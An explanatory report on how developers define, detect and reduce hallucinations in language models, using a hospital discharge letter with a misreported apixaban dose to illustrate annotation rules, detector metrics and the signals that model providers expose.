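# Choosing how to detect or reduce hallucinations in a deployed language model

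## What a hallucination is and what a developer can see of a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots, search assistants and document-drafting tools run on such models, and all of them sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. More precisely, a hallucination is output that conflicts with, or lacks support in, the reference for the task. The reference is whatever the output should agree with, such as a document supplied to the model, a set of retrieved sources, or the state of the world at a certain date. The term does not imply that a model perceives anything. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces it to machine translation, where it described fluent output that was disconnected from the source sentence.

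There are many methods for detecting hallucinations in a deployed model and for reducing them. Which ones a developer can use depends on how much of the model they can see and whether there is anything reliable to check its output against.

### How a model produces text, and why the text can be wrong

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe text generation as a loop. The software combines the user's text with any standing instructions into a prompt, then splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists using the model's weights, which are values set during training, and produce a probability for every token that might come next. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The software picks one token,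 usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. The loop stops when the model produces a special end-of-response token.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after it, the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. No step in the loop compares the text with a record or with the world. A high probability means that a token fits the preceding text, given patterns in the training text, so a false statement can have a high probability.

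In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has learned what birthday statements look like still cannot work out a date that was rare or absent in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Later stages of training often aim to reduce hallucinations, and some techniques do, but they argue that hallucinations persist because developers tune models to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the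 model would get for saying "I don't know".

An early mistake can also lead to more mistakes later in the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. Brunello lists this effect as "snowballing".

### A discharge letter and a question about ibuprofen

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters from patients' records and then answer patients' questions about the letters. One patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and takes apixaban, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. The entry in the record is "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily", but the model writes 5 mg twice daily in the letter.

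A busy doctor might sign this because the mistake is plausible. The US regulator's label for apixaban, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, recommends 5 mg twice daily for most patients with atrial fibrillation. It recommends 2.5 mg for those who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. "5 mg" is therefore probably the more common continuation in the medical text that a model learns from, and a reader who does not open the record has no reason to doubt it. The patient would take double the prescribed amount of a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Britain's National Health Service, in *how and when to take apixaban*, advises anyone who has taken more than the prescribed dose to seek urgent help.

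A few days later the patient asks the assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with apixaban. The answer is in published guidance, not in the record. According to the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, patients on apixaban can take paracetamol but should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source the model was given, while factuality means that it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. The two often coincide, but the hospital's letter shows how an output can have one without the other.

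| Statement in the letter | Record | Reality | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg | Patient takes 2.5 mg | No | No |
| Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg, entered in error | Patient takes 5 mg | Yes | No |
| Apixaban raises the risk of bleeding | No mention | True of the drug | No | Yes |

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) report a case like the last row. A news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. They call such content a factual hallucination because it is true but absent from the source. They also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not support. The 5 mg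 dose is an intrinsic hallucination, and an invented penicillin allergy would be an extrinsic one.

The middle row is a real hazard in hospitals. In *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department*, García González, Teixeira-da-Silva and colleagues (2024) note that the medication listed in an electronic prescribing system does not always match what the patient takes. They had a pharmacist rebuild the list from several sources. In *REAMINAS*, a retrospective study of emergency admissions, a significant number of the discrepancies at admission remained in the discharge letter, and some involved high-risk drugs. The same paper cites work on geriatric wards where up to 41% of admission discrepancies reached the letter. An assistant that copies the record perfectly will repeat these errors, and a check for faithfulness to the record will not catch them.

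A dose can also be wrong without any hallucination. A doctor may have prescribed 2.5 mg to a patient who should have had 5 mg. According to *Can a Single Measurement of Apixaban Levels Identify Patients at Risk*, about half of patients in daily practice receive the lower dose without meeting the label's criteria. *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* cites an association between such underdosing and up to a five-fold increase in stroke risk, though the evidence is retrospective and sicker patients may be the ones who get the smaller dose. A letter that reports this prescription is both faithful and factual, since the doctor did prescribe 2.5 mg. A check of the letter would therefore miss the error, which only a review of the prescription could catch.

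So a developer has to choose the reference before measuring anything. The instructions for labelling hallucinations in *AgenticSum* (2026), a clinical summarisation paper, treat the source note as the only truth and forbid any use of medical knowledge, so they measure only faithfulness. That suits the letter, but it would mark a correct warning about ibuprofen as a hallucination, because the warning is not in the patient's record. For the patient's question, the reference has to be trusted guidance on medicines. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) adds that the choice should include a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. In the hospital, a sensible rule might be that the record determines what the letter contains, and that a pharmacist reviews any conflict between the record and the patient's own account.

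Researchers still disagree about how much inference a faithful text may contain, and the answer strongly affects measured hallucination rates. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), the rate in clinical notes fell from 35% to 9% when the automated judge accepted reasonable medical inference. Even these lenient rules count a specific dose with no equivalent in the source as a hallucination.

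### Three levels of access to the model

Developers differ in how much of the model they can see. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detection methods, sorts the methods into three levels by the signals they need.

With black-box access, the developer can only send text in and get text out. They can see that the letter gives the dose as "5 mg", but not how close the model came to writing "2.5 mg". They can still ask the model how confident it is, or generate the letter ten times and check whether the dose changes. If seven drafts have 5 mg and three have 2.5 mg, some of the drafts are wrong. If all ten have 5 mg, the dose is still wrong, but the agreement would look reassuring.

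Grey-box access adds token probabilities, often as logarithms called logprobs. Suppose that where the dose begins, the model gives "5" a probability of 0.62 and "2", the start of "2.5", a probability of 0.31. The logprobs are then ln 0.62 ≈ −0.48 and ln 0.31 ≈ −1.17. The developer can now see from a single draft that both doses were likely candidates, but cannot tell from the probabilities which one is right. Jurafsky and Martin note that language models are not well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign do not match how often they are correct. A low probability may also reflect only a choice between equivalent wordings, such as "twice daily" and "two times a day".

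White-box access lets a developer read and change a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while the model processes text. The developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of error in the activations. They can also use steering, which alters activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, or knowledge editing, which changes a few weights so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact.

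The levels are nested, so a developer with white-box access also has the text and the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights, has all three. Anyone who rents a proprietary model over the internet has only what the provider returns, which varies by provider and model. Sources differ slightly on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* classes access to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text) as grey-box, while Li and colleagues class all internal representations as white-box. Li and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing a method, because a provider can return probabilities without exposing anything inside the model.

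### Whether there is evidence to check against

Access to a model is different from access to a reliable source for checking its answers, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer may have all of a model's weights but no trustworthy source on the topic, or may see only the model's text output but have the document that settles the question.

The hospital is in the second position when it checks the letter. It has the record, so it can break the draft into claims, the smallest statements that a checker can judge separately, and look for support for each one. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) describes an established method, FActScore, that tests each claim against trusted evidence, and warns that in clinical text the result depends heavily on how consistently the text is split. For a dose, a short program that compares two numbers may be enough. Both checks need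 only black-box access, and they catch the 5 mg error even when all ten drafts contain it.

The available sources cover the patient's questions less evenly. The NHS guidance is explicit about ibuprofen but gives no verdict on most herbal remedies, because there is not enough information to call them safe with apixaban. If the assistant says a herbal tea is harmless, the hospital has no source that confirms it. The hospital can use signals from the model, such as disagreement between repeated answers, token probabilities or a probe, or it can have the assistant decline to answer. These signals are indirect because they reflect how the model produced the answer, and a model can give a false answer without showing any sign of uncertainty.

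If the record used as evidence is wrong, a case included in the table above, comparing the model's output with it will not reveal the error. The model's signals will probably not help either, since copying a clear entry is an easy prediction.

### Detectors, mitigations and how to score them

A detector scores an output for the risk that it is hallucinated but doesn't change the text, so the 5 mg stays in the letter, now with a warning attached. A mitigation makes hallucinations rarer, for example by changing the prompt, the weights or the draft. The two often work together. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector marks the unsupported parts of a clinical summary, the model rewrites those parts, and the researchers then use this feedback to train models to prefer faithful summaries. The distinction still matters for testing,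 because a detector can work well even when the model errs constantly, and a successful mitigation doesn't flag the remaining errors.

Detectors need their own measures of performance. For example, a detector might score ten draft letters from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a higher risk of hallucination. Four of the letters contain a hallucination and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The other six are correct and score 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

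- The threshold is the score above which the hospital acts on a letter. At 0.50 the detector flags 3 hallucinated + 1 correct = 4 letters.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated letters that the detector flags: 3 / 4 = 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct letters that it flags by mistake: 1 / 6 ≈ 17%.
- Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. If every flagged letter goes to a pharmacist, the abstention rate is 4 / 10 = 40%.
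- AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated letter scores higher than a random correct one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the hallucinated letter scores higher in 21 of them: 21 / 24 = 0.875. Random scores would give about 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, and Li and colleagues use it as their main measure. Their figures exclude responses in which the model declined to answer. To use a detector, however, a hospital has to pick a threshold. If it lowers the one above from 0.50 to 0.28, recall rises to 4 / 4 = 100%, but the false positive rate doubles to 2 / 6 ≈ 33%, and the pharmacist reads six letters instead of four. At 0.50, six letters go out unread and one of them is wrong. A usable assistant would also produce far fewer than four bad letters in ten, and when errors are rarer, the same recall and false positive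 rate mean that most flags are false alarms.

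## Annotation studies of what counts as a hallucination

The detector scores for the ten draft letters relied on existing labels that marked four letters as hallucinated and six as correct. Annotators produce such labels by checking each output against a written definition, and the number of hallucinations they find depends on both the definition and the annotators. Published definitions differ on whether a true but unsupported statement counts as a hallucination, whether harmless errors count, and whether annotators label phrases or whole documents.

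### A general definition and its critics

Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe in the output. To apply the definition, a developer specifies three things. The reference world is the reference for the task, together with any rules for reading it. The view is the part of that world the model gets to see. The conflict policy determines which source prevails when two disagree. An annotator then splits the output into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. For an output y produced from an input x:

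y contains a hallucination ⇔ at least one claim c in y has T(x, c) = false

T is the truth value of the claim under the chosen reference world and conflict policy. For the discharge letter, the reference world is the patient's record and the policy is that the record overrides anything the model learned in training, so "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is false.

Older definitions of hallucination judge a model's output against different references, depending on the setting. The reference is the source text in machine translation and summarisation, the real world in open question answering, and the current state of the page for a model that operates a web browser. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination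 when judged against the passage but correct when judged against the real world.

The view does not affect the label. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature is wrong even if it has no access to any documents, because Jon Fosse won. The view does matter for choosing a remedy, since retrieval works by showing the model more of the reference world.

Unsupported statements fit Liu and colleagues' definition less easily. If a model invents a penicillin allergy and the record never mentions penicillin, the record does not contradict the claim. An annotator might therefore mark it "unknown", and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues' summarisation example avoids this problem by treating the source article as complete. If the hospital treats its allergy records the same way, the invented allergy counts as false. Without such a rule,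 their definition is narrower than that of Maynez and colleagues, who count any addition the source does not support. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, though they acknowledge that some of it is harmless.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, describe the disagreement as two rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. Under both rules, a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail is hallucinated, and a correct answer with no added detail is not. The rules differ on a correct answer with a true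 detail that the reference lacks, which is hallucinated only under the faithfulness rule.

The word "modelling" in Liu and colleagues' definition causes a separate difficulty. They want "hallucination" to cover only errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, not errors of planning or errors that arise because training rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. Their formal test, however, checks only the claims in the output. When DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, it produced a false claim, which the formal test counts as a hallucination, but the cause may have been the incentive to guess. An annotator who sees only text cannot tell these causes apart, so the formal test is the part of the definition that annotators can use.

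Liu and colleagues also answer three rival views. The first is that hallucination is mainly a failure to express uncertainty. They reply that an assistant that admits it is unsure avoids a false claim but may still fail at the task. The second is that retrieval will solve the problem. They point out that a model can misread what it retrieves, and that some answers require inference. The third is that a common definition adds little, because summarisation, question answering and web browsing already have their own measures and remedies. They argue that a common definition helps predict where a remedy will transfer. For instance, retrieval helps with facts stored in documents, but much less when the reference is the state of a running program. The third objection still has some force for a hospital, because the definition lists the choices to make but leaves them all open.

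Other researchers prefer a list of error types to a single test. Zhang and colleagues distinguish output that conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, or with established facts. If a letter gives 2.5 mg in one paragraph and 5 mg in another, an annotator can see that it conflicts with itself without opening the record. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 categories across a range of writing tasks. Detailed types can help a developer find the cause of an error, but they also give annotators more chances to disagree.

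### How benchmarks differ

A benchmark is a collection of labelled outputs on which researchers score detectors. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare hallucination benchmarks by what they call provenance, typology and granularity.

Benchmarks differ in provenance, or how their errors arose. Some collect errors that models made in normal use, some provoke errors, for example by withholding the passage a question depends on, and some insert errors into correct text. Inserted errors are easy to produce in any quantity, but a detector may learn to recognise the insertion procedure, and a good score on them does not guarantee a good score on natural errors. The hospital would therefore learn more from letters its own assistant drafted than from letters in which someone had altered the doses.

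A typology is the set of labels annotators can assign. A yes/no label doesn't distinguish a dose that the evidence contradicts from a remark that the evidence doesn't support. More detailed schemes record how a statement relates to the evidence, or what kind of mistake it is, such as a wrong name or a faulty inference. Belikova and Rykov find many rough correspondences between schemes but few exact equivalents, so a developer cannot directly convert one benchmark's labels into another's.

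Granularity is the size of the unit that annotators label, such as a whole response, a claim or a span (a marked stretch of text). To illustrate its effect, Belikova and Rykov compare a single detector prediction with character-, word-, entity- and sentence-level annotations, using the usual metric for each, and get scores from 0.27 to 1.00. This is one constructed example, so it doesn't show how much scores usually vary.

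Suppose a detector highlights "5 mg" in the apixaban error, and the annotator has marked "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". The detector has covered 4 of the 25 marked characters, so its overlap score is 16%. If the benchmark checks only whether the detector found the sentence containing the error, the same highlight scores 100%.

Annotators disagree about boundaries in this way. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps every annotator's marks instead of merging them. Of the 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that both annotators made the same number of separate marks and one annotator's marked text was inside the other's. These annotators had probably noticed the same error but marked different amounts of the phrase around it.

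They then treated each annotator's marks as if a detector had produced them, and scored them against all the text the other annotators had marked. The average score was 0.07 when the metric required identical boundaries and 0.75 when it accepted any mark inside a reference span. A low span score can therefore reflect a strict metric as much as a poor detector. However, a detector that marks just one character in every reference span gets a perfect score on the lenient metric. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the lenient metric with a measure of overlap.

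### Labels with different practical weight

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied material, and had annotators mark the hallucinated spans. The annotators labelled each span as either a conflict with the material or baseless, meaning the material did not support it, and as either evident or subtle. One answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 for the best ultrasound pictures, while the source gave weeks 24 to 30. The annotators labelled this an evident conflict.

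Niu and colleagues have two rules for cases that a hospital will also meet. They count a true statement as a hallucination if the source material does not support it, but tag it so that other users can exclude it. They also count it as a hallucination when a model reads an empty field as "no", such as by saying that a restaurant has no outdoor seating because that entry in its listing is blank, or that a patient has no allergies because the allergy field is blank.

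The distinction between conflicts and baseless statements matters for choosing a detector. On RAGTruth, the detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) had a recall of 76% for evident baseless information and 83% for subtle baseless information, but only 16% for evident conflicts and 18% for subtle ones. In the question-answering data, conflicts made up 2,349 of 31,335 hallucinated characters, or about 7%, so a detector could miss every conflict, including errors like the 5 mg dose, and still find more than 90% of the hallucinated text. Some studies remove the information that would reveal this weakness. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, reduces RAGTruth's labels to a single yes or no per response, and acknowledges that this is a simplification.

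*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also classifies hallucinations by how a reader would view them. Its annotators labelled 660 summaries from ten models. A "benign" hallucination is absent from the source, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it, so a reader would accept or welcome it. An "unwanted" one contradicts the source, or is neither supported by the source nor true. "Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable people might differ.

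Measured rates depend heavily on which of these labels count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, which placed it fourth of the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign hallucinations, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose from 39% to 66%, and it lost first place to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates are too high to represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose passages on which existing detectors often disagreed, but comparing the labels is still informative because the summaries were the same throughout.

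In medicine, what a reader might do with an error often matters most. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count output as a medical hallucination if it contains a factual error, an inconsistency or a claim that authoritative clinical sources do not support, and if the flaw "could alter clinical decisions". A doubled dose in a discharge letter would therefore qualify, but a misspelt street name would not. Their annotators also graded risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic), using a framework from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. This kind of definition focuses attention on dangerous errors, but annotators have to predict a clinician's behaviour as well as compare two texts.

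### How often annotators agree

The studies report agreement in different statistics.

| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Whether a response contains a hallucination | 91.8% |
| Niu and colleagues | Which spans are hallucinated | 78.8% |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Whether a short answer is factually correct | Cohen's kappa 0.808 |
| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted, or consistent/benign | Krippendorff's alpha 0.679 |
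| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted, questionable, or consistent/benign | Krippendorff's alpha 0.58 |
| Kim and colleagues | Type of medical hallucination | Jaccard-like index 0.272 |
| Kim and colleagues | Level of clinical risk | Jaccard-like index 0.347 |

A plain percentage includes agreement that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

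Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 43.1% of responses. If both annotators had labeled responses as hallucinated at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.431² + 0.569² ≈ 51% of them. They actually agreed on 91.8%, which corresponds to a kappa of about (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.83, close to Valjakka and colleagues' result. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with more than two annotators.

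The Jaccard index divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used. If one doctor chooses labels A and B and another chooses B and C, the index is 1/3. An index of 0.272 means the doctors shared only about a quarter of the labels they used, though Kim and colleagues call their values moderate. In one example, a model had put a patient's history in chronological order. One doctor objected that it left out a gastric bypass, another that it ignored the timing of two earlier visits, and a third that it placed findings at the wrong visit.

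The agreement figures in the table cannot be compared directly across studies because the statistics, texts and annotators differ. For example, Kim and colleagues' seven annotators judged responses to long and difficult case reports, while Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators judged answers to short questions. The two rows from Bao and colleagues can be compared directly because the same people labelled the same summaries, and agreement fell when "questionable" became a separate category. Even the higher of these two figures came after discussion, and agreement was as low as zero in the first round, when annotators worked alone.

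Annotators can also agree on a label that is wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained annotators to label sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

### A written definition for the hospital

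The hospital can now write its own definition. The rules below are one reasonable set.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reference | For the letter, the patient's record at the time of drafting. For patients' questions, NHS guidance on medicines, with the record for facts about the patient. |
| Conflict between record and guideline | In the letter, the record prevails and the annotator sends a query to a pharmacist. In an answer, the guideline prevails unless a doctor has recorded a different decision for this patient. |
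| What counts | Any claim that conflicts with the reference or lacks support in it. |
| Unit | The claim. The annotator marks the shortest phrase that makes it wrong. The hospital also reports the share of letters with at least one hallucination. |
| Severity | Serious if believing the claim could change treatment or a decision to seek care, otherwise minor. |
| Omissions | A separate count, against a checklist of medicines, allergies and follow-up appointments. |
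| Correct inferences | Acceptable if they follow from the reference by arithmetic or by the meaning of a term. An inference that needs clinical judgement counts as unsupported. |
| Abstentions | A separate count. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, but "your record lists no allergies" is a claim. |

Under the conflict rule, a letter passes if it correctly reports a prescription of 2.5 mg, even though that dose is unsuitable, and the pharmacist receives a query. A letter that reports 5 mg counts as a hallucination because it misreports the prescription, even though 5 mg matches the guideline. Answering the ibuprofen question requires both sources, since the patient's doctor may have agreed to an exception.

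Severity has two grades instead of the six Kim and colleagues used, because the doctors in their study often disagreed about risk. The grade is separate from the decision about whether a claim is a hallucination, so disagreement about harm does not change the overall hallucination rate.

Omissions need their own count because a missing medicine leaves no phrase for the annotator to mark. Zhang and colleagues also treat incompleteness as a different problem from hallucination, although one doctor in Kim and colleagues' study labelled the missing gastric bypass "unsupported". An omission can also create a false claim, as when the letter introduces a list with "these are all your medicines" and leaves out apixaban.

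To try out the rules, suppose the patient is 82 years old and weighs 58 kg. The record contains "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily", a blank allergy field and no reason for the choice of dose. Four drafts of the letter each include one of these sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Your apixaban dose is 5 mg twice daily. | Hallucination (conflict, serious) | The record has 2.5 mg. |
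| You have no known allergies. | Hallucination (baseless, serious) | A blank field may mean that nobody asked. |
| You take 5 mg of apixaban in total each day. | Not a hallucination | 2 × 2.5 mg = 5 mg |
| You are on the lower dose because of your age and weight. | Hallucination (baseless, minor) | The patient meets two of the label's criteria, but the doctor recorded no reason. |

The sentence about age and weight is the most debatable. It is probably true, and a doctor reading the letter might find it helpful. Vachhani and colleagues' more lenient judge accepted reasonable medical inferences, so it might well have accepted this one.

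If each draft contains 20 claims and the other 19 are correct, the hospital has 80 claims in four letters. Its hallucination rate depends on the rule:

| Rule | Share of claims | Share of letters |
|---|---|---|
| As written above | 3 / 80 = 3.75% | 3 / 4 = 75% |
| Clinical inferences also acceptable | 2 / 80 = 2.5% | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Only contradictions count | 1 / 80 = 1.25% | 1 / 4 = 25% |

Every row uses the same letters. A supplier that counts contradictions per claim could report a rate of 1.25% for an assistant that, by the hospital's own rules, hallucinates in three out of four letters.

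Valjakka and colleagues measured a shift of this kind on real answers. They asked GPT-5-mini to label 300 answers from a small model, Mistral-7B, first under a faithfulness rule and then under a factual-correctness rule. It labelled 89% as hallucinated under the faithfulness rule and 54% under the factual-correctness rule. A human annotator who applied the factual-correctness rule labelled 51% as hallucinated. A further test varied the length and structure of the instructions separately from the rule, and showed that the rule caused the difference. The size of the shift depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 54% of the same answers as hallucinated under the faithfulness rule and 52% under the factual-correctness rule.

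Before relying on the definition, the hospital should have two pharmacists independently label the same sample of drafts and then rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. It should report kappa, because the percentage of labels on which they agree would be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Two pharmacists who each flagged 3.75% of claims at random would agree on about 93% of them.

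## Provider documentation of what models expose

The hospital defines what counts as an error in a letter, but if it rents a model, the provider decides which signals are available for finding one. The hospital's software sends requests to the provider's API, an interface for programs. Each request can include settings, such as temperature, or options to return extra information, such as token probabilities.

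As of early December 2026, documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely supports the view that closed models expose less than they used to. All three have removed temperature control from leading models. OpenAI no longer supports token probabilities on GPT-6 Astra, and Google has withdrawn them from its Gemini 3 series. There are exceptions, and the providers have explained few of these changes.

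### Token probabilities

OpenAI restricts access to token probabilities when its recent models use reasoning. These models can generate intermediate steps before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they do so. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, developers should remove the temperature and token probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and may still return probabilities with reasoning off. The guide does not explain the restriction or cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

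Token probabilities from a reasoning model would also be harder to interpret. Suppose the model concludes in 60% of its runs that the apixaban dose is 5 mg and in 40% that it is 2.5 mg, then gives the dose it has settled on a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of 5 mg in the letter is:

P(5 mg | record) = 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

A single draft would show 0.99, because each token's probability depends on the reasoning before it. The hospital would have to run the model several times to see the uncertainty.

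Google introduced token probabilities (logprobs) and later withdrew them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until the day of the post, then began to fail with an error that the model did not support logprobs. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, though this one fits the error message. It gives no reason for the change and does not settle whether Gemini 4 will support logprobs.

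Staying on an older model to keep the probabilities is risky too. J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. On 18 September 2026, Google (2026) announced that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available to existing users until further notice. Google then deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Since 1 December, the Gemini API has sent requests for them to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital whose detector relied on probabilities from 2.5 Flash would have had four weeks to replace it. If the hospital missed the notice, a different model would now be answering its requests for 2.5 Flash.

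OpenAI's support for logprobs has changed in both directions. A participant in the OpenAI developer forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* said that the original GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs, while the later GPT-5.1 returned them.

### Temperature and repeated samples

The providers document the loss of temperature control more clearly. In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, along with top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the most likely tokens. In its guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google says that the API ignores all three settings and that future generations will return an error. As of 3 December, Google Cloud was telling developers to remove them for Gemini 4. The reason it gives, for the 3.x models, is that the model manages its own sampling "for optimal results". In the same guide, Google still suggests experimenting with sampling settings to improve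 performance.

As of 4 December, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the same three settings, as on Claude Fable 5.1, and warns that some values return an error. Anthropic and Google also no longer let developers supply the opening words of an answer for the model to continue, so the hospital can't start the letter with "Your apixaban dose is" and see which number follows.

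Without control of temperature, the hospital cannot tell how much the provider's settings affect the variation between drafts. Temperature, T, rescales each token's probability p:

P(token i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In the earlier example, "5" had a probability of 0.62 and "2", the start of "2.5", had 0.31. If the software considers only these two tokens, at T = 1 the model writes 5 mg in about 67% of drafts, and all ten drafts agree on it about 2% of the time. At T = 0.5, it writes 5 mg in 80% of drafts, and all ten agree on it about 11% of the time. If a provider lowered the temperature without notice, the drafts would agree more often even though the model's original probabilities for the two tokens had not changed.

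The hospital can still get several drafts from any of these models by repeating the request. Some APIs can return several answers to one request, but Google Cloud lists this option among those to remove for Gemini 4. Repeating the request costs more because the hospital pays for the input each time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens on 24 October. At those prices, ten drafts from a 6,000-token record, each with 2,000 tokens of output, would cost 10 × ($0.06 + $0.10) = $1.60. OpenAI charges less for cached input.

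### Reasoning and fine-tuning

Developers can see some models' reasoning, though often only in part. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Gemini users in Agent Studio, a Google development tool, can view the full thinking process. Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much it reasons, but developers cannot turn reasoning off. They can receive a summary of the reasoning or leave it hidden. The API also returns encrypted reasoning blocks, which developers send back in later turns but cannot read.

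Only the account that created one of these blocks, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic says this rule protects private information the blocks can contain and hinders "distillers", who collect one model's output to train another. Neither reason explains the loss of temperature control.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that the developer supplies. OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-6 Astra. Google Cloud describes a tuning service for Gemini but recommends testing the newest models without tuning first, since they may no longer need it. A developer who moves to a new Gemini version has to run a new tuning job.

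With a service like this, the hospital could submit examples of good discharge letters, and the provider would train a version of the model on them for the hospital to use. The training would change the model's weights, but the hospital could not read the weights or the activations, so it could judge the result only by testing the output.

### Models with downloadable weights

Developers who run a model themselves have white-box access to it and can control the temperature and the number of samples without depending on a provider's settings. Recent models with downloadable weights include Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo.

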